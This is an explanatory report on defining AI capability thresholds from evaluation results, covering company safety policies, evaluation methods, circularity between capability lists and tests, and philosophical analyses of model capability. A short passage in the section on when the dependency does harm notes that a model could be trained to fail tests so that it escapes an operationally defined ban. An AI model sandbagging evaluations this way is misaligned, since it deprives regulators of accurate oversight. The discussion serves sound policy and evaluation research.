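# Defining AI capability thresholds that depend on evaluation results

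## What a capability threshold is and why it needs evaluations

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which a rule begins to apply. A company, a legislature or a group of treaty drafters sets the level in advance, usually by describing something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and attaches an obligation to it, such as tighter security around the model or a halt to its development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a typical example from Amazon's safety policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of twelve company policies. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it could teach someone without expertise to produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and could do so materially better than an internet search or other public sources. Amazon has committed to applying safeguards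 to any model that reaches this threshold.

The reasoning behind such rules is that much of a model's danger comes from what it can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a model that helps chemists find new medicines may also help a terrorist find new toxins. Regulating all models would burden many harmless ones, and it would be too late to start regulating after the first disaster. So the rules have to target the models that have the dangerous ability, and someone has to find out which ones do.

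### Capability and evaluation

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model with a web browser, a week of running time and careful prompting can do things that it couldn't do in a single reply. A model can also have a capability that it doesn't normally use. If developers have trained it to refuse questions about nerve agents, it may still have the knowledge to answer them, and a thief who stole the model could try to train the refusals away.

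An evaluation is any test or study that gives evidence of a model's capabilities. A model acquires its capabilities from data rather than having developers program them line by line, and some appear unexpectedly during training. Nobody can list them by inspecting the finished model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) says that, because people lack the tools to fully understand these models, their true abilities can only be estimated through indirect tests and expert judgement.

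An evaluation can be an indirect measure of a dangerous capability. Suppose a tester gives a model a piece of software with a security hole to see whether it can discover such holes. If the hole was in the training data, the model may have memorized it. If it wasn't, the model may look it up online. The tester can cut off internet access, but real attackers have it, so the test would then match the real danger less closely.

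### Risk thresholds, compute thresholds and red lines

Rule-makers can also set thresholds on things other than capability, such as risk. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds are the most principled kind because harm is what everyone ultimately cares about, but for AI they are also the hardest to use. A risk estimate has to account for how many people would want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society's defences would hold, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates still highly unreliable.

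A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate this number before the model exists, but it is only a weak guide to what the model will be able to do. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

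Capability is a better proxy for risk than training compute is, and people can test it more easily than they can estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out from that which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and rely mainly on these capability thresholds when making decisions.

A red line is a threshold that may not be crossed, whatever safeguards are in place. The start-up Magic's policy lists a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and fund itself through cybercrime as a capability that would call for strong protective measures. This makes the ability a capability threshold, but not a red line. It would become a red line if a treaty banned any model that had it, even one with strong safeguards.

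The term "capability threshold" is used in two ways. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of experts for the OECD, defines it by a model's capabilities together with adequate safeguards, and notes that other people use it for the capabilities alone. Under the first definition, a company could claim that a dangerous but well-guarded model is within its threshold, while under the second the model has already crossed it. This report uses the second definition and treats safeguards as part of the response once a model reaches the threshold.

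### The four pieces of a threshold clause

Gekker and colleagues describe how to design a threshold. The designer starts from a decision somebody has to make, such as whether to allow a model's release. The designer then identifies a threat, for example that software developers employed at a power station might use the model to attack it, and asks which ability would make a critical difference to those people. They can already program and they know the plant, so help with either adds little, but moving through its network from one machine to the next would be new to them. Finally, the designer sets the level at which this ability becomes dangerous, perhaps the point at which standard security software would probably miss the intrusion. Gekker and colleagues insist that experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed that level. Arguments about where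 to set the level should take place during the design stage, before anyone has a result to defend.

Written out in full, a threshold clause has four pieces:

1. the capability, named in words;
2. the indicator, a measurable result that stands in for the capability;
3. the cut-off, the value of the indicator at which the threshold counts as reached;
4. the consequence, meaning the rule, safeguard or prohibition that then applies.

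Bengio and colleagues call a commitment of this shape an "if-then commitment". The "if" comprises the capability, the indicator and the cut-off.

For example, Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy has a short clause on automated AI research, which addresses the worry that models might speed up the development of further models until nobody can keep up. DeepMind sets the threshold at a model that people have already used to speed up their work on AI, to the point where progress in the field is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The consequence of reaching the threshold is a particular level of security for the model. The clause therefore includes a capability and a consequence, but it has no indicator because it does not specify how to measure AI progress. That also leaves it without a cut-off, since "substantially" could mean a rise of a third or of a thousand per cent.

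Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose the two missing pieces. Their indicator is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many separate tests. They take a company's past models and work out how many points a year the score used to climb; call this r₀. For a new model they take its score C₂ and release date t₂, and the score C₁ and date t₁ of an earlier leading model from the same company. The recent rate of progress is

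r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

and the company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times r₀ over a stretch of at least three months. The figures fit clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published: three months at five times the normal pace yield twelve months of extra progress, and so does a year at double the pace. The baseline has to come from a fixed period in the past. With a moving one, a steady acceleration would keep lifting the trend, and no model might ever break it.

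Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, too recent for the three-month condition, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November 2025. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is about 43.6 points a year. The baseline, calculated from the gain between two Claude models from 2024 and 2025, was 16.4 points a year. The newer rate is 2.7 times the baseline, which is below the threshold.

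They warn that their readings of the scores are imprecise, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If all four scores were wrong by a full point in the direction that favours finding the threshold crossed, the ratio would still be only about 3.4. The baseline is less reliable because it is based on two models, but it would have to be roughly half as steep to change the conclusion.

The index still doesn't fully match DeepMind's clause about progress that AI itself brings about, because it registers faster progress from any cause, including a company buying far more chips. Anterola and colleagues admit this and reply that a sudden acceleration might deserve extra precautions whatever its cause. That may well be right, but a rule based on that reasoning would be different from the one DeepMind wrote.

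### The piece that is usually missing

Most company policies name capabilities, and most name consequences, but like DeepMind's clause they tend to lack an indicator and therefore a cut-off. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared, but only two companies, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition, either numerical or verbal.

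Microsoft writes in its policy that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the understanding of these risks is young and changing. But nobody outside the company can tell when such a threshold applies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats precision as what lets a threshold work as a trigger. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

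Even the capability can be underspecified. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that some clauses about automating attacks on well-defended targets do not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. A company that tests with novices may then underestimate what experts could do with the same model.

A threshold can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The indicator and cut-off are both exact, but the test measures the model's safeguards by recording how often it refuses, so a model could know a great deal about pathogens and still pass.

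### The main kinds of evaluation

The cheapest indicators are scores on question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring key. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures practical knowledge of laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models score about 52% on it, compared with about 22% for human experts. Anyone with access to the questions can repeat such a test and compare models on it. But the test stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top. A good score also does not show whether the model could guide a person through a real experiment.

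Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it act. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) built a much larger task, a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, and recorded how far each model got. Anterola and colleagues regard this as the best public stand-in for the abilities described in companies' cyber clauses, but warn that it does not directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed.

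In an expert assessment, specialists work with the model themselves and judge what it can contribute. They often do this through red-teaming, where they act as attackers. Specialists can follow up promising leads, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But the findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and which tools the model gets. Bengio and colleagues caution that a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

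The remaining kind of evaluation is a trial with human subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the design in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. One group works on a task with the model, a control group typically works without it, and the researchers compare their performance. The difference is called uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

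Comparing how people perform with and without a model comes closest to measuring what clauses like Amazon's cover, which is the help a person gets. Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran such a comparison at the research organisation RAND for a 2024 report. Teams planned a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others using only the internet. The viability of their plans showed no statistically significant difference. This result applies only to the models available at the time and to plans on paper.

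Trial results also depend heavily on the choice of control group. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* objects to the common practice of comparing a new model with earlier ones. Each model may add only a little to the last, so the total increase can become very large without any single comparison causing concern.

### From company policies to law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework within months, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The first edition of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covered these three policies.

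At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the circumstances of use. Most of the companies that later published a policy chose capabilities.

Legislators have since built on the companies' documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with that framework. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act goes further and asks for measurable risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities. In California, a developer that violates its own framework faces fines of up to a million dollars, although Stelling and colleagues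 observe that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court deciding whether a company ignored its own threshold would first need to know which test result would have meant crossing it, and most of the policies don't specify that result.

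## The circular dependency between listing capabilities and testing for them

Where a capability threshold specifies no test result, a legislature could list the forbidden capabilities and attach a test and a pass mark to each, so that courts would not have to guess whether a system had crossed the threshold. But the people writing the list would want to see test results before deciding what to include, and the testers would want to see the list before deciding what to test.

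Complaints about this circularity often mix up three dependencies. The first concerns meaning, since a rule-maker may define a capability operationally, as whatever a named test measures. "Expert knowledge of virology" would then mean only a score above 50% on a certain set of questions. The second concerns knowledge, since testers build tests for listed capabilities, while the people writing the list learn from test results what should be on it. The third concerns time, since a model must exist before it can have test results.

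The dependencies in meaning, knowledge and time need different remedies. A rule-maker can avoid the dependency in meaning by describing the capability in words. Better science may weaken the dependency in knowledge. Neither remedy removes the dependency in time, because even with a perfect list and perfect tests, there must be a model to test.

### The argument in five premises

Here is a reconstruction of the argument that lists and tests get in each other's way:

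1. A prohibition must name what it prohibits.
2. It binds only if somebody can show a breach.
3. Only an evaluation can show a breach.
4. Testers can build an evaluation only for a capability that somebody has already described.
5. People learn largely from evaluations which capabilities matter, and at what level.

So nobody can finish the list before the tests, or the tests before the list.

Premise 1 is hard to fault as a point about law, since people can't obey a rule without knowing what to avoid. But a rule can restrict one thing to prevent another, as speed limits restrict speed to prevent crashes. Limits on training compute are a counterexample to the premise, because they prohibit training above a set amount of computation without naming any capabilities.

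Premise 2 is too strong. A company's safety team may stop a project because of a suspicion that would never convince a judge, and the rule has then worked without anyone proving a breach. The premise becomes plausible when a company has a lot of money at stake in a release and insists that its model is below the threshold, because someone then has to prove otherwise. Even then, the premise would not hold under proposals to reverse the burden of proof, which require the developer to show that the model lacks the capability.

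Whether premise 3 is true depends on what counts as an "evaluation". If any study that gives evidence of a capability counts, including an expert's assessment, the premise is nearly true. The exception is evidence from real use. If a model has already emptied a bank's accounts, we don't need a benchmark to show that it can. A ban defined by such outcomes would be an exception to the premise, but it would apply only after the harm had happened. If "evaluation" means a test with a scoring key fixed in advance, the premise is false, because courts decide whether a driver was reckless without a scoring key. People who propose that experts judge a model against a verbal standard are denying the premise in this narrower sense.

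Premise 4 matches the order of work that Gekker and colleagues recommend, in which the test comes last. Testers can't choose tasks for a capability until they know what it is. But the description can be rough, and the needs of testing already influence it. Gekker and colleagues note that finding security holes in software could count as one capability or as several, divided by type of hole, and they advise choosing whichever version allows efficient evaluation. Thresholds written as test scores contradict the premise, because the test comes first and the capability is defined as whatever the test measures.

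The word "largely" in premise 5 is necessary. Gekker and colleagues look for abilities that remove a bottleneck for attackers, help with the hardest part of their work, or let them operate on a much larger scale. Identifying these mostly takes knowledge about attackers, which specialists in crime or weapons can supply without running a model. They are less able to say what level of ability is dangerous. For example, nobody can work out from the biology alone how good a model's laboratory advice must be before a novice succeeds with it. Models may also have useful abilities that no specialist thought to ask about. A treaty with a fixed list of forbidden capabilities conflicts with this premise, since its drafters would have to know enough to write the list by the time of signing.

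The argument shows only that people can't finish the list of capabilities and the tests separately. Premise 4 requires only a rough description, and premise 5 allows a first list based on other knowledge, so people can start with a rough list, build rough tests and improve both. Those who propose an outside body to keep revising the definitions accept all five premises and don't aim for a final version.

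Gekker and colleagues, who build such tests professionally, write that people usually work out the risk and the critical capabilities at the same time. They find this acceptable as long as it results in clear thresholds. Their advice is based on experience in cybersecurity, and they say experiments to validate it still need to be done.

### Once around the circle

Suppose a treaty bans any model that can do a week of a skilled researcher's AI research unaided. The ban specifies a length of time, but testers would still have questions about how to apply it. Is a week forty hours of work, or seven days of continuous machine time? Is the skilled researcher a doctoral student, or a senior engineer who could do the student's week of work in two days? May a person choose the problem for the model? Does the model get ten chips or ten thousand, and how often does it have to succeed?

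The testers choose fifty projects that each took an experienced researcher about forty hours. A person gives the model each project's question, then leaves it to work alone with a fixed computing budget. If the model matches the researcher's result on at least half of the projects, it has the capability.

The first model, A, succeeds on thirty projects, which puts it over the threshold. But when the testers read its work, they notice that nearly all thirty projects involved improving a number, such as the speed of a training run. The model tried hundreds of variations and kept the best one. It made almost no progress on projects where the researcher had to work out why a promising idea was failing. Some of the drafters now say they never meant to ban automated trial and error, which laboratories have used for years. Others reply that much AI research is trial and error, so it counts. They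 could have had this argument before the test, but they didn't know they disagreed until they saw the result.

The next model, B, succeeds on only ten of the fifty projects and is therefore legal. But researchers who spend ten minutes each morning correcting its mistakes finish a week's work in a day. If the drafters were worried about AI development running out of control, B should worry them more than A does, and "unaided" was the wrong word. They replace it with a clause about how much a model speeds up a research team. The fifty projects are now nearly useless, because measuring a speed-up takes an experiment with human subjects, which will probably produce surprises of its own.

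The loop from list to test and back is the dependency in knowledge. There would have been a dependency in meaning if the drafters had settled their argument by defining "a week of research" as success on half of the fifty projects. Model B would then lack the capability by definition, and no one could argue that the test had missed it. The dependency in time is that the treaty prohibited model A from existing, but its developer found this out by testing the finished model.

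### Defining a property by its test

When a model gets nearly everything right on the hardest test available, testers have trouble telling how capable it is. Percy Bridgman, who won the 1946 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on high pressures, had a similar problem. He reached pressures nearly a hundred times greater than anyone before him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), all the existing gauges broke down at such pressures, and he had to devise a succession of new ones as he kept breaking his own records. This made it hard to know what pressure he had actually reached.

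Bridgman's answer, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, later known as operationalism, length is what people get by laying rulers end to end. Nobody can lay rulers to the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light there and back. That is a different operation, so strictly it measures a different quantity, and the two should have separate names, "length-1" and "length-2". Bridgman allowed them to share a name as long as both operations gave the same numbers wherever people could use both, but he regarded this as a practical convenience.

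Bridgman had good reason to be strict about definitions. Einstein had shown that physicists were talking about distant events happening "at the same time" without having settled how anyone would determine it. Bridgman thought they would have avoided this confusion if they had been in the habit of asking what operation would settle it. A clause about "substantially accelerating" research may be hard to apply for the same reason.

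The standard objection, which the philosopher Donald Gillies raised in 1972, is that a test that defines a property can't be wrong about it. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for instance, treated hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding. On a strict reading, a sick rat that has refused food for two days would be extremely hungry. Tolman knew that hunger was also a feeling and used the definition only as a tool for his experiments. But a strict operationalist can't say that the measure was wrong about the sick rat.

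The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a related objection from realists, who think that measurement estimates something that exists independently of it. Scientists work hard to reduce measurement error, which makes little sense if a quantity has no value apart from the measurement. Similarly, a tester who finds that an AI model had memorized the answers wants to report that its score was too high. Under an operational definition, the tester can't say this, because the capability has no value apart from the score.

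Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts without end. If a treaty defines a capability as nothing more than a result under certain test conditions, then a longer time limit or a new set of tools makes it a different capability, and a developer could argue that the treaty bans only the old one.

Bridgman later conceded that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A milder version survived in psychology, where researchers came to treat operational definitions as provisional. They specify what will count as evidence of hunger or anxiety, and they expect to correct the specification. They can then ask about a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. A threshold clause can use a named test in the same way, provided it also describes the capability in words, so that people can judge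 the test against the description.

### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

That raises the question of how anybody could do the judging. If tests are the main way of finding out about a capability, what can a tester compare a test with? The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang studied the same difficulty in the history of the thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his book of that name, breaks it into steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature, which nobody can observe directly. They infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. For this they need a law that gives X as a function of Y:

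X = f(Y)

To check whether they have the right function, they would have to know both Y and X. But if they already knew X, they wouldn't need the thermometer.

This was a practical problem, because thermometers with different liquids disagreed. Even if their makers set them all to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26 when mercury reads 50. The physicist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the expected temperature. In one comparison the calculation gave 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. De Luc declared mercury the natural choice. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton objected in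 1808 that the mixing experiments were of little use until someone had settled this, and it's hard to see how anyone could have done so without a trustworthy thermometer.

Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which he reasoned they must do whatever temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one type of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault used air for high temperatures from then on.

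His check could eliminate bad instruments, but it couldn't prove that a good one was right. If two types of thermometer had each been perfectly consistent but disagreed with each other, he couldn't have told which was right. AI testers can use the same check by writing two sets of virology questions to the same specification, giving both to one model and comparing the scores. If the scores differ, something is wrong with the test, but even if they match, the questions may still be measuring how well the model remembers textbooks.

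The philosopher Bas van Fraassen frames the general problem as two questions: what counts as a measurement of a quantity, and what is that quantity? According to Tal's survey *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013), van Fraassen and Chang both accept that nobody can answer either question without the other, but deny that the circle is vicious. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold, then corrected the concept of temperature and their thermometers in successive rounds, so theory and measurement came to fit each other better. This process looks unjustified only if one demands a starting point free of all assumptions.

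Ernst Mach held the older view that the choice of liquid was a convention, with no fact about which one expands evenly until people have picked a standard. This view might appeal to a regulator because it suggests that one can simply pick a test. Tal replies that scientists weren't free to pick whatever they liked, because the choice of air rested on detailed experiments on which instruments gave reproducible results.

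Tal is more doubtful about properties such as well-being, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. What counts as well-being depends partly on ethical judgements that vary with context, and repeated measurement may never make those judgements converge. Dangerous capabilities seem to combine the two cases. Whether a model can move between machines on a company's network is a matter of fact, and tests of it could improve much as thermometers did. Deciding how much of that ability is too much involves a judgement about acceptable harm, which better instruments won't settle.

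### Four levels between a concept and a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluators should borrow from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. It adapts Adcock and Collier's four-level scheme. The right-hand column shows the scheme applied to the imaginary research ban.

| Level | What it contains | In the research ban |
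|---|---|---|
| Background concept | everything that people mean by a term | "doing AI research", in all its senses |
| Systematised concept | one explicit definition, tied to things that people can observe | completing projects that take an experienced researcher forty hours, given only the question |
| Measurement instrument | the tasks, scoring rules and procedures | the fifty projects and the instructions for marking them |
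| Measurement | the results | thirty successes out of fifty |

Researchers move down the table by defining the concept, building the instrument and applying it. They then question the results and may revise the instrument or the definition. Wallach and colleagues complain that people in machine learning tend to skip the definition and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, several benchmarks are presented as measures of mathematical reasoning, but MATH was designed to measure problem-solving, while FrontierMath was designed to measure contributions to mathematical research. Some scores on mathematical reasoning also track how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should be irrelevant to reasoning.

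The habit seems to be widespread. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found more than half rested on a disputed definition or on none. For a little under half, the creators reported no evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what they said it did.

The circle is easier to locate with these levels. An operational definition merges the systematised concept with the instrument, which leaves no separate concept to judge the instrument against. The dependency in knowledge arises from working down the table and back up. Wallach and colleagues expect people to do this more than once, because practical matters such as cost often force them to refine the definition. The dependency in time arises when testers apply the instrument, because they need a model's outputs to do so.

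Many company thresholds give a background concept and some tests, but little definition to connect them. When a result surprises people, as model B's did, they can't tell whether the test or the definition was bad. An explicit definition also lets more people take part. Wallach and colleagues point out that policymakers and affected groups can argue about one, whereas few people outside machine learning can argue about scoring code.

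People can also adopt an operational definition without deciding to. Branford and Kraft describe the benchmark RealToxicityPrompts, which uses an automatic tool, the Perspective API, to score how hateful a model's output is. It has become an accepted standard for toxicity despite known biases. In practice, "toxic" now means whatever the tool gives a high score, and the tool is about to shut down.

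Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an example of one background concept with several systematised versions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI into five families and rates each as low, partial or high on several criteria. One criterion is whether competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome. On this criterion, definitions based on outperforming humans at cognitive tasks get a partial rating because they don't specify which tasks count. OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" also get partial ratings. Two families score high. One requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the full range of abilities in a standard psychological theory. The other, from François Chollet, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning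 new skills and measures it with the ARC-AGI puzzles. A sixth position, that no single definition is possible or even desirable, gets a low rating.

Aguilera Briones then considers the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim could succeed only under the first kind of definition, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Systems showed serious gaps on the psychological tests, such as poor long-term memory, and also fell short on ARC-AGI. Newer systems may well get different verdicts, but how a clause about "AGI" applied would still depend on which definition the court adopted.

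Both high-scoring definitions rely on existing tests, and being easy to apply doesn't make them correct. Aguilera Briones warns that a test designed for human memory may not measure the same thing in a machine. ARC-AGI also illustrates Bridgman's problem. When its makers replaced the first version with a harder one, they explained the change publicly, but scores on the two versions were not comparable. No family is rated high for keeping a stable meaning over time. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would agree with the ratings.

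### When the dependency does harm

The dependency in meaning is harmful when somebody can change the score without changing the ability. A developer could train its model to fail the fifty research projects, and under an operational definition it would have removed the capability. Defining an offence by a measurement can work well when it is hard to change the score without changing the danger. Many countries, for example, prohibit driving above a set blood alcohol level, however well the person drives. Researchers established the link between alcohol and crashes independently of the legal limit, and drivers have few ways to lower the reading other than drinking less. It would be hard to claim the same for most AI benchmarks, because few have a clear definition. Rule-makers can still avoid this harm, because they don't have to let the test define the capability.

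The dependency in knowledge is the only real circle of the three, and the history of the thermometer suggests that it is usually harmless. It becomes harmful when nothing outside the circle can be used to check it. *Notes to Operationalism* (Chang, 2019) quotes Bridgman's complaint about a "vicious circle" in measuring extremely short times. Such times had meaning only through the equations of electrodynamics. Physicists doubted whether those equations held at that scale, and could test them only by using the same times. They could compare two methods for lengths that both rulers and light could measure, but they had no second method for these times.

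Capability thresholds tend to be set just beyond what existing models can do. Wallach and colleagues list several ways of checking a test. One is to compare it with a test that has already been validated, which works only if such a test exists. A better check is whether the scores predict something outside the test, such as whether models that score well at breaking into practice networks also help criminals break into real ones. For the worst dangers, that evidence would be actual harm, which nobody wants to wait for.

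The circular dependency also causes harm when developers can change the list of capabilities after seeing their models' test results. Model A's developer, for example, would have had an incentive to claim that trial and error isn't really research. Aguilera Briones considers a threshold unstable if people can change it retroactively, no matter who changes it. A revision that applies only to future models avoids this problem.

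How much these problems matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions that must settle a public verdict from those meant to trigger protection early, which can tolerate more false alarms. If a company tightens its security because of a rough test and later finds it didn't need to, it has wasted some money. A treaty that would ban the model needs a much better test.

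Testing can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold only after it has done so. A rule about release can still work, because testers can evaluate the model between the end of training and the release date. But the delay defeats a rule against creating such a model, and it weakens any rule about dangers that begin in the laboratory, such as theft of the model or reckless use by its developers. Testing at intervals during training shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, uses this point to argue for limits on training compute.

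The most serious case is a red line against creating a model whose existence would be a catastrophe. Correcting a definition over successive rounds requires results from models on both sides of the line. Regnault could overheat thermometers to test them, but the people drafting this red line would have to define it correctly using only models that hadn't crossed it.

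## What it means for a model to have a capability

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold even when they can test the finished model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one piece of test software and 99.9% with another on the same puzzles. A rule for models that score above 80% would apply to Astra only if the second score is used.

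The claim that a model can do X is incomplete without test conditions, just as the claim that water boils at 90°C is incomplete without the air pressure. The test conditions are the tools, time, computing budget, prompting and scoring rules used to measure the capability. If a threshold clause leaves them out, there may be no fact about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Succeeding if it tried

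In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapt an old analysis of human ability, on which someone can swim if she would swim were she to try.

Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he gets them wrong in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability. If he gets them all right because he has already seen the same vases with labels, his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. So a test result alone doesn't establish whether a person has the ability.

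On their definition, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries to do X. The model is only the trained network, and the background conditions include the prompt, the procedure for choosing words from the model's predictions, and any software around the model.

An output counts as an attempt at X if being directed at X is the best explanation of it, so "trying" doesn't have to mean that the model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test in which the output should change when testers change the input in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, it should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to output 57 whatever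 it is asked would answer the original question correctly, but would still output 57 after the numbers changed.

Researchers have used this kind of check on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as treating a conclusion as valid when it shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples that researchers had written to make those shortcuts fail.

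Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, testers discard the outputs that weren't attempts at the task and calculate the success rate on the rest. Discarding more outputs leaves weaker evidence about the model's capability.

The definition also explains what happens when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model tries less often, but when it did try, it would succeed as often as before. Harding and Sharadin note that such training can easily be undone, even unintentionally by later training.

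A model that never tries, whatever the prompt, is a problem for the definition. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that training had removed the capability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the definition could also require the model to have some real probability of producing the output that would count as an attempt. A regulator would then have to find out whether any prompt, including ones nobody has thought of, raises that probability.

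### Luck, tools and further training

A model that breaks into a practice network once in a hundred attempts lacks that capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, because it isn't reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also requires the probability of success to exceed a minimum, to exclude lucky guesses. It sets a separate, much lower threshold for tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving. A success rate of one in a hundred could fall between the two thresholds.

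An attacker who can keep trying may not care. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a hundred independent attempts and 95% in three hundred, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying to break in. Retrying is less useful when failures have serious consequences. Somebody following a model's instructions for making a nerve agent can't work through three hundred versions, and the first could kill them. The calculation also fails if the 1% comes from a model that always breaks into one weak network in a hundred and never into the others. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be a concern.

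For Harding and Sharadin, a model that succeeds only with added tools has the capability, because tools count among the background conditions and one favourable set of conditions is enough. They also say that once the software around a model becomes complex enough, it makes sense to treat the model and software together as a new model.

ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, test software that let the model write and run its own programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes and another to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it had tested on the same games had no code interpreter. This makes sense when comparing the model with people. A rule about dangerous uses has less reason to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools, since criminals have code interpreters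 too. But the rule should exclude tools that do the dangerous part by themselves, such as a search engine that returns the finished answer.

A model that succeeds only after a little further training is harder to classify. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require explicit training. By that distinction, the original model lacked the capability. Harding and Sharadin agree that the trained model is strictly a different model, but they take success after very little training as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing the training requires might measure how difficult the ability is to bring out.

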